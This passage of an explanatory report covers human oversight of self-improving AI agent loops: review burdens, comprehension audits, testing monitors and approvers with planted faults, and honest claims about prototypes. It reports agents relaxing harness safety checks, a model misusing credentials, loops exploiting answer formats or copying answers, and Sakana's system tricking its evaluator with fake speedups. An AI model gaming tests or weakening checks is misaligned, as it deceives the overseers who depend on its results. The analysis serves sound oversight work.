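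In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments each, on average, than people's did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. These findings are compatible with those of Bodkin and colleagues, who counted comments per line, because a large change can attract more comments in total and still have fewer per line.

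Reviewers also choose which changes to check. Among the projects in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that merge some changes without review, agents' changes to tests skipped review 69% of the time and their bug fixes 25%. That may be sensible in ordinary software, where a bad test rarely harms users directly. The owner of a self-improving loop should not copy this pattern, because the loop's tests are part of its evaluator, and a weakened test can let through every later fault of the same kind.

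### Skills that never form

An approver with plenty of time still needs to understand the change. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Bodkin and colleagues quote them as finding that AI use impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, "without delivering significant efficiency gains on average". Weaker developers choosing to rely on AI cannot explain the difference, because the experiments assigned AI use at random.

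A reviewer of a harness needs those skills. But the experiments involved people learning something new, so they show that AI use can prevent a skill from forming, not that experts lose skills they already have. This is still relevant to a loop, because if round 59 introduces a new tool, even experienced reviewers of round 60 are beginners with it. If they learn about the tool only from an agent's summary, they may never understand it well enough to object.

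People who oversee agents are under strong pressure to rely on summaries. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They have responded with what the researchers call "meta-work", which includes monitoring chains of agents and building tools that make the agents' activity visible. This may be a good use of their time, but it gives them practice in running agents rather than in doing the work the agents do.

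### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit to test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research work understand it. Independent experts question them, and they have to explain the work without help from AI. If nobody can, the company pauses any release that depends on the work. The proposal is written for frontier AI companies and has not been tested, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that the grading rules are immature.

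**Selection.** The auditors follow the company's work over months and choose contributions to audit. A contribution is a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. It could involve hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed them and accepted the result answers for all of it. In a harness loop, one promoted version would be a natural unit to audit. The auditors pick some contributions because of warning signs, such as little human review, and others at random. By the sampling formula given earlier, if a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

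To prepare, the auditors read the code, results and decision records without telling the team. They may then decide that a meeting is unnecessary and explain why in a short report, but they must go ahead with any audit chosen by random draw.

The team learns of the audit shortly before the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes. Team members can use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, how it fails and what changed during development. Team members must say if they learned an answer only after accepting the work, because the audit tests what they understood at the time.

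**Tiers of understanding.** The standard depends on the subject, and the team can meet it collectively.

| Tier | Subjects | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, software behaviour and the process followed | At least one person can answer each question adequately |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | At least one person has given each question due thought |
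| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

Somebody would have to explain why the shop's agent has an identity check and what happens if a customer fails it, but not why the underlying model sometimes ignores an instruction.

A team passes, fails, or passes on condition that it fixes a lesser gap by a deadline. One critical gap is enough to fail. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the auditors record that they could not assess the work, and the company treats this as a failure until the meeting happens.

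After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the contribution, including internal ones, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. If failures recur, the whole unit is suspended from releasing anything and may have to withdraw earlier releases.

The team can ask for corrections to a draft report and then appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new meeting would give the team time to study. The pause stays in force during the appeal.

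### Whether the audits would be worth it

The time an audit takes depends mostly on preparation. If each audit takes 40 hours of preparation and a 90-minute meeting with two auditors and three team members, 17 audits a quarter would take about 810 hours, the work of one to two full-time people. A frontier company could easily spare that time, but a five-person team could not. A small team could instead ask a colleague from another department to question it for half an hour about each version before promotion. This would be less independent and less expert, but it would show whether the team could answer questions about its work.

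Rehearsed answers are harder to deal with. Short notice and unexpected follow-up questions make cramming difficult. Bodkin and colleagues also want a blameless process, in which no individual suffers for a poor answer, so that people have less reason to bluff. But a failed audit can delay a product that many colleagues are waiting for, and a promise not to punish anyone won't remove that pressure. Someone who crams does understand the harness better afterwards, but their answers hide the fact that they approved it without understanding it.

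The auditors need access to source code, internal documents and planned releases, and enough expertise to recognise an answer that is plausible but wrong. Few outsiders have that expertise, and those who do may depend on the companies they would audit for income or research access. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to embed outside evaluators, which could provide much of the access, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

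A sceptic could object that tested behaviour matters more than understanding, because an agent might be safe even if nobody can explain it, and might harm people even if its team can explain the harness perfectly. The results from So and colleagues partly support this objection. Their tests measured how often Qwen3-30B misused credentials when different safeguards were missing, which nobody could have worked out from the harness text alone.

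The same results also show that tests aren't enough, because the gates accepted deletions that caused no visible harm in the test batches. Someone who knew what each safeguard was for could have asked what would happen if another one failed. The best reason to require understanding is that people need it to decide which tests to run and when a good score is irrelevant. Understanding is a poor substitute for the tests, so a team that passed an audit would still have to run them.

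### Measuring whether oversight works

An owner can also measure how well reviewers perform, with less work than a full audit. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how researchers divide their time. If a loop's accepted changes double while the hours spent on review stay the same, each change gets half as much review time on average. These records are fairly easy to collect, but they don't show whether reviewers were concentrating.

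Patterns in the approvals can help show whether reviewers are judging what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, whether reviewers spend no longer on complicated changes than on simple ones, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to it. For example, an approver who knows that a manager is timing them can leave the review window open while doing something else.

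Chan and colleagues also propose retrospectives on defects, which they consider the most laborious of their oversight measures for companies. Bodkin and colleagues describe these as examining how much human and automated review each defect received, how severe it was and how long it took to find. For a loop, this would include tracing each fault found after promotion to the change that caused it. If seven of ten such changes never reached a person, the owner should change the sorting rules, but if people approved seven of them, the problem lies in the review. Retrospectives come only after the damage is done and count only the faults that somebody found, so a team that never looks for faults will appear to have few.

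Deliberate tests show sooner whether an approver can judge changes. Chan and colleagues suggest directing an AI system to subvert research and checking whether the oversight in use catches it. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mainly tests automated oversight, but an owner can also test the approver by placing bad changes in the normal queue. Software should prevent planted changes from taking effect if they are approved, as in Anthropic's experiment. Approvers should know that such tests happen, but not when.

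As with monitors, a small test gives only a rough detection rate. If approvers refuse 14 of 20 planted changes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. A test of this size is too imprecise to compare two approvers, but it can show whether a review catches almost nothing. The planted changes should include weakened wording as well as deletions, because So and colleagues found that models rewriting a harness usually relaxed checks instead of removing them. The owner also has to plant some harmless changes that look suspicious, or an approver could score perfectly by refusing everything.

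### What an approver needs

An approver needs enough time to read the change and the evidence, and to ask for more evidence. They also need to be competent in the particular task, as the EU rules already require of overseers of high-risk systems. To stay competent, they need to practice the task regularly without help. In the shop, the approver might handle a few address changes by hand each month, which would have taught them why the identity check exists.

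An independent approver gains nothing by saying yes. This rules out anyone whose bonus depends on Friday's promotion and the engineers whose job is to raise the score. The approver also needs the authority to refuse without first persuading a manager, and the refusal has to stop the software. Accountability also helps. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

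All of this fails if too many cases arrive, so the owner has to set a daily limit. In the faster version of the shop's loop, people had 21 decisions a week to make under the criteria (ten edits to safeguards, ten new tools and one promotion). At the times assumed earlier, these take 34 hours, not counting the alerts that other staff handle, so one full-time person could in theory make them all.

But suppose a person can review carefully for only three hours a day, or 15 hours a week. The shop then needs three approvers, each taking no more than two average cases a day. If it has only one and doesn't limit the caseload, that person has an average of 43 minutes for decisions that need 97. If it does limit the caseload, the approver makes about nine decisions a week and 12 more join the queue, so nearly 50 changes are waiting within a month.

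The three-hour figure is an assumption, which the owner can test by planting changes at different times of day and after different numbers of cases. If the person approving catches fewer planted changes after the second case, the limit is two cases. When the queue is full, the loop has to wait, or the owner has to stop it from proposing changes that need a person's approval. Letting the excess changes through automatically would remove human approval from the changes that most need it.

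## How to describe a controlled prototype truthfully

Boards, customers and regulators rarely see a self-improving loop run, so they depend on the owner's description, which is often a few reassuring phrases. Even an owner who reviews the loop carefully can misinform them, because whether such a phrase is accurate, misleading or false depends on facts it leaves out.

### Four common claims

The table gives the facts that decide the matter for four phrases that owners often use.

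| Claim | True if | Misleading if | False if |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Self-improving" | The loop writes and keeps its own changes, and the result beats the original on held-out tasks | The gain appears only on tasks the acceptance gate used, or depends on human help the owner doesn't mention | People write the changes, or the result is no better |
| "Human in the loop" | The process waits at stated points until a named person decides | The approval gate exists but nobody used it, or the approver doesn't read what they approve | The process carries on without an answer |
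| "Controlled" | Limits outside the loop's reach restrict what it can do, and somebody has tried to break them | The limits are only instructions in a prompt, or nobody has tested them | Candidates act on real users or outside systems |
| "Fully logged" | Complete trajectories go to storage that no agent can alter | The logs are complete but the phrase suggests that people read them | Runs or steps are missing, or agents changed the records |

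In a harness loop, the underlying model stays the same and the gains may stop, though many readers will take "self-improving" to mean that a system keeps getting more capable by itself. Zhang and colleagues report that improvement in Hyperagents levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

The phrase "self-improving" can also hide a lot of human work. In *Most "self-improving" AI agents don't actually improve*, loadbearingtech looked at nine loops in production and found only two whose owners disclosed enough to justify the term. One was a tax-preparation agent built by OpenAI and Thrive. The share of its draft returns that were at least 75% correct rose from about a quarter at launch to 86% six weeks later, because engineers kept asking accountants to explain, field by field, where they disagreed with the agent.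 "Improved with six weeks of accountants' corrections" would describe it better than "self-improving" does. The blog post's title also overstates the finding, because an owner who discloses too little may still have a loop that works.

Some readers take "human in the loop" more strictly than others. Spain's AI agency, for example, reserves it for a person who intervenes in every action before it takes effect, so an owner who means one approval every Friday should say that instead. The phrase also doesn't specify how closely the person looks. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Someone who works that way could still approve every change.

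A truthful description of a controlled prototype states the limits on the system and any exceptions to them. The Hyperagents experiments ran in containers with "no general external network access". The word "general" allows for exceptions, presumably including calls to externally hosted models. Listing those exceptions would tell a reader more than calling the prototype "controlled".

Hyperagents also comes close to the best available standard for "fully logged". Zhang and colleagues logged all prompts, tool calls, outputs, code changes, failures and results, and released the logs so that anyone could audit them. But a hyperagent can edit its own logging, so an auditor would want to know which records came from code the agent couldn't edit.

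### Demonstration, prototype, pilot and production

People also use the names for stages of development loosely. The stages differ in who the system can affect and what we can conclude from its results.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The owner shows runs that they have chosen | The agent has done the task at least once |
| Controlled prototype | The loop runs in a restricted environment, with limited permissions and no direct effect on real users | How versions compare on tests, and whether the safeguards held there |
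| Limited pilot | A capped number of real users or cases, with an end date and staff ready to take over | How the agent behaves with this group over this period |
| Production use | People rely on the agent in their ordinary work | Results and incidents over time, for a system that may keep changing |

Whether a system is a controlled prototype depends on what it does, whatever its owner intended. Replit, which makes coding tools, has a loop in which an agent finds product issues and writes fixes. According to loadbearingtech, changes that pass a simulated test go into an A/B test, which compares versions on different groups of users, and then a person decides whether to ship them. If those are live users, the changes reach them before the person decides, so the loop would be in production with an approval gate near the end, and would not be a controlled prototype. A prototype that accidentally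 reaches an outside system is also not controlled during that period, and its owner should give the dates.

An agent and the loop that improves it can be at different stages, so a description should give the stage of each. In the earlier example, the shop's agent was in production, while the loop ran on simulated conversations. Calling the whole system a prototype would hide that the agent handled 5,000 customer conversations a week.

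### What a description should contain

An honest description answers ten questions, with counts, totals and dates wherever possible:

- **What may the loop change?** Zhang and colleagues set a good example with an appendix that lists both the editable parts and the fixed ones.
- **Where does it run, and with what permissions?** Chan and colleagues count lists of AI permissions among the easiest oversight measures for a company to start with.
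- **How many candidates did it try and keep?** The best of 80 candidates looks better than it is, so a score means little without this number.
- **How did the final version do on held-out tasks?** The answer needs the original version's score and a range of uncertainty.
- **What share of trajectories did people read, and what share did monitors read?** A single figure for "reviewed" combines two very different kinds of reading.
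- **How did the owner check the monitors?** The answer should give the number and kinds of planted cases, and how many the monitors caught.
- **Which approval gates exist, and which did people use?** For each, the owner should state how often it stopped the loop and how often the person refused.
- **When else did people intervene?** This covers manual fixes, restarts and results that somebody picked by hand.
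- **What failed?** Incidents that a safeguard blocked belong here too.
- **What did nobody test?** Readers tend to assume that silence means there was no problem.

A claim of "no incidents" needs particular care. If people read 50 of 6,000 trajectories and no monitor read the rest, the accurate claim is that they found no incidents in those 50.

### Three published statements

Zhang and colleagues write that "human oversight is maintained throughout all experiments". In their safety discussion, they give useful detail about containers, time limits and logs, but they don't explain who provided the oversight, what those people read, or whether anyone ever stopped a run. The statement would be true whether one researcher glanced at the scores each morning or three read every code change, so readers can't judge how much oversight there was. This isn't a reason to doubt the statement, since the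 researchers set up the experiments and wrote about what the agents did. The released logs can't show how much oversight there was unless they also record what the people did. A sentence of the same length could have given the number of code changes that people read and the number of runs they stopped.

The paper's account of its results is much easier to check. Zhang and colleagues write in one figure caption that self-improvements "accumulate across domains and runs". In the text, they report results from grading mathematics solutions, where hyperagents that had already evolved on other tasks reached 0.640 on held-out problems (interval 0.550 to 0.720) and hyperagents that started fresh reached 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680). They also report that the difference is not statistically significant, so readers can see why the caption might be too confident.

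*HarnessX* lists human approval as one of the system's three oversight mechanisms. A gate can send edits above a chosen risk level to a person, but the paper notes in brackets that this was "not exercised in our automated experiments". Nobody has therefore found out whether the gate stops the right edits or whether a person would refuse any. Without the note, a reader would reasonably assume that people had approved the risky edits.

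The paper also openly reports that in round 10 of one run, the loop accepted an edit that exploited the answer format, and that traces of how the score had risen revealed this a round later. It warns that none of its gains were measured on held-out tasks. But the abstract gives the average gain without that warning, and many people read only the abstract.

Reporting the best round can also hide a loss. In the GAIA run that ended at 49.5%, the agent finished 24.3 points below its starting score. The paper's cost table lists the gain as 0.0% because no round beat the starting score. That figure suggests the agent stayed the same, though a careful reader can work out what happened from the table's note that the peak equals the initial score. If the average also counts this run as zero, counting the 24.3-point loss instead would lower the average by about 1.6 points (24.3 divided by 15).

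Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development depends on how "leads" is defined. Bodkin and colleagues quote the definition as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". This is the second-highest level on a scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, developed by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic has found no area of this work in which Claude is fully autonomous.

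The company also described its method in some detail, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anyone who relies on the 26% figure should ask how often human raters would agree with that model, and whether the index weights tasks by number, hours or importance. The weighting matters because Claude could lead about a quarter of all tasks but a much smaller share of the difficult work.

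The definition includes human approval, so it would be wrong to cite the 26% as work that nobody oversees. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the person to understand what they approve. They add that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a measure of staff understanding, or a threshold in its figures at which it would limit automation.

At Anthropic, a monitor checks every agent action before it runs, and a separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 go to people, according to Mint. IT之家 reports that one or two in every thousand pieces of agent activity are flagged. If both figures count the same thing, people read roughly one record in one to two million through this review process. Staff also see the work of their own agents, so people read a larger share overall, but "100% monitored" clearly refers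 to checks by software.

A defined term can lose its definition as soon as other people repeat it. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) keeps the quotation marks around "leads", but the headline of Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, replaces the word with "drives", which isn't a level on the scale. Ghaffary also writes that Claude collaborates on about 90% of the work, although that figure includes the tasks Claude leads, and describes the computing power Anthropic gave to safety work as spending on "safety monitoring". An owner can't prevent such changes, but can make them less likely by putting the definition in the same sentence as the number.

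### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI had to correct a claim about a system that had exploited a flaw in its evaluator. The system, the AI CUDA Engineer, used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. It improved the kernels rather than its own harness, but like a self-improving loop, it used automatic tests to choose among candidates. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used AI library. In the original report, Lange and colleagues called the collection of kernels "A Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset".

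Outsiders tried to confirm the speedups and could not. One of them, a Twitter user, examined some of the kernels and found that the system had bypassed the correctness check (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*). By 24 February, Sakana had conceded that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company added that combining evolutionary search with language models can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

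Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that Sakana used, describes one such exploit. The candidate kernel does nothing, but the evaluator reads the output from memory that still holds the correct answer from an earlier calculation, and marks the kernel as correct. The kernel also appears extremely fast, because doing nothing takes almost no time. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) gives examples of cheating kernels that passed the benchmark's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

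The kernels were "verified" only in the sense that they had passed Sakana's own tests. The description "passed our automated checks, which nobody outside the company has examined" would have remained true after the discovery. A 100-fold speedup is also a reason to read the code before announcing the result, just as a jump in an agent's score is a reason to read its trajectories.

The correction was possible because Sakana published the kernels along with the claim. Other researchers still use the archive, but with precautions. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its results with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers take Sakana's fastest supposedly correct kernel, review it for gaming, and move on to the next fastest if it fails. More than a year later, users of the archive were still doing checks that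 the word "verified" had implied were already done.

### When a false description breaks the law

Sakana publicly corrected a technical claim, but a false description can also bring legal trouble, depending on who makes it and who relies on it. In orders issued in March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which deals with statements to investors, found that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had made false claims about their AI. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data to make its AI better at choosing investments, but it couldn't do so. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The firms paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 respectively, without admitting or denying the findings.

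Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company that was then publicly traded, told investors that its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders. In January 2025, the SEC found that most orders placed through the version built on Presto's own technology needed human help. It also found that Presto had not disclosed that an earlier version ran on another company's technology. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid no penalty. A company can violate one of the provisions the SEC applied through negligence alone, without meaning to deceive anyone.

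Private companies are also covered when they raise money. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were actually completing them by hand. The allegations had not been proven when the charges were announced.

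All four cases concern companies accused of exaggerating their AI. The owner of a self-improving loop may be more tempted to claim human oversight that nobody provided than to exaggerate the AI. The same legal principle should apply if a reasonable investor would consider the oversight important, which seems likely for a product that could harm customers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers against deceptive practices by most businesses, though not by banks. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive, and a correction in small print may not be enough to fix a misleading headline. Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before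 they make it, so a company would need supporting records before putting "A human reviews every change" on a product page. An internal report about a prototype that nobody sells would normally fall outside these rules until the company used it in marketing.

California's SB 53 is narrower. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a frontier company runs self-improving loops internally, its claim that "people oversee all our automated research" could count as a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The same claim by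 the owner of an invoice agent would not, since the law covers neither the company nor the harm.

### One paragraph, rewritten

Suppose an invented billing company builds a loop that improves an agent for answering questions about invoices. Its draft press release reads:

> Our self-improving AI agent gets smarter every day. In a fully controlled environment, it has already raised its success rate by 42%. A human is in the loop at every stage, and every action is logged and reviewed.

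The agent does not get smarter every day, because the run lasted three weeks and has ended. The 42% is the relative increase from 50 to 71 tasks solved out of 100, and those were the tasks that the acceptance gate used. A person was involved at four moments, not at every stage, and "reviewed" mostly means that an AI monitor read the records. A corrected version could read:

> For three weeks in May, an automated loop rewrote the prompts and tools of an agent that drafts replies to questions about invoices. The loop could not change the underlying model, the tests, the logs or its own permissions. It ran on an isolated server with copies of old questions, and no customer received its replies. It tried 60 versions and kept nine. On 200 questions the loop had never used, the last version wrote 122 acceptable replies and the original wrote 104, a gain of 9 percentage points (95% interval: 2 to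 16). An AI monitor read all 6,500 run records and flagged 130. Staff read those and 100 others chosen at random, together 3.5% of the total. When we planted 40 faulty records, the monitor caught 31. The loop stopped three times for an engineer's approval, and she refused one change. Staff also halted it once, after some versions copied answers from a file we had left on the server. We removed the file and discarded those versions. For two days the server could reach an internal software store by mistake, but network records show that no agent used it. We have not tested the agent with live customers, hostile messages or any language except English.

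The interval comes from comparing the two versions question by question. The last version got 38 questions right that the original got wrong, and 20 wrong that the original got right. The standard error of the gain is √(38 + 20 − 18²/200) / 200, or about 3.8 percentage points, and the interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the 9-point gain. The true gain could therefore be too small to matter.

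The corrected version is too long for a press release, but a shorter one can still be true: "In a three-week test without customers, an automated process raised our invoice agent's score on new questions from 52% to 61%. People read 3.5% of the run records." The company can link to the full version.

To decide what happens next, a board needs to know the cost, who is responsible for the loop, the worst thing the agent could do in a pilot, and what the review could have missed. The monitor missed nine of the 40 planted faults. Even if staff found no faults in the 100 random records, up to 3% of the unflagged records, or about 190, could still contain one. A board that hears only about the 9-point gain may approve a pilot that the evidence does not yet support.

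Customers mainly need to know whether the prototype affects them. The company should tell them that the service they use has not changed, and whether the old questions included their names or account details. If a pilot follows, customers will need to know when an AI drafted a reply, whether a person checked it, and how to get a mistake corrected.

A regulator has to be able to check the account, so the company should supply the exact versions, its definitions of "acceptable" and "faulty", the planted cases, the dates of the network error and the original logs. It should also explain the agent's intended use, because legal duties often depend on it. The company should separate what it measured from what it inferred. For example, "Network records show that no agent used it" is a measurement only if the records cover the whole two days.

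### Whether disclosure helps rivals and attackers

Most of this list would do little to help competitors copy a company's loop. For example, it wouldn't help them much to know that the loop kept nine versions out of 60 or that people read 3.5% of the records. The valuable parts are the prompts, code and test tasks, which an honest description can leave out. A company might also object that the description would help attackers defeat the loop.

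The concern about attackers is more serious. If the company published its monitor's detection rate for each kind of fault, a thief would know which kind the monitor usually misses. Publishing network details or unrepaired faults carries a similar risk. The owner should also keep these details, and the held-out tasks, where the proposer cannot read them.

These are good reasons to give different readers different amounts of detail. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive measures only with outside auditors or key government decision-makers, and recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals. The billing company could publish its monitor's overall detection rate, give an auditor the breakdown by type of fault, and describe the network error in public once engineers had fixed it. It should also say what kind of information it has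 withheld, so that readers don't take a gap to mean that no problems were found.

The drawback of confidential disclosure is that it relies on the few people with access to find the errors. Somebody with no official role discovered Sakana's false speedups by looking at published kernels. An auditor might have found them too, but only if they had thought to check the evaluator's memory. Publication is therefore better where it would create no real danger. A company that has to keep something secret can leave out the detail, but secrecy doesn't justify a phrase such as "human in the loop at every stage" when the loop stopped for a person only three times in three weeks.
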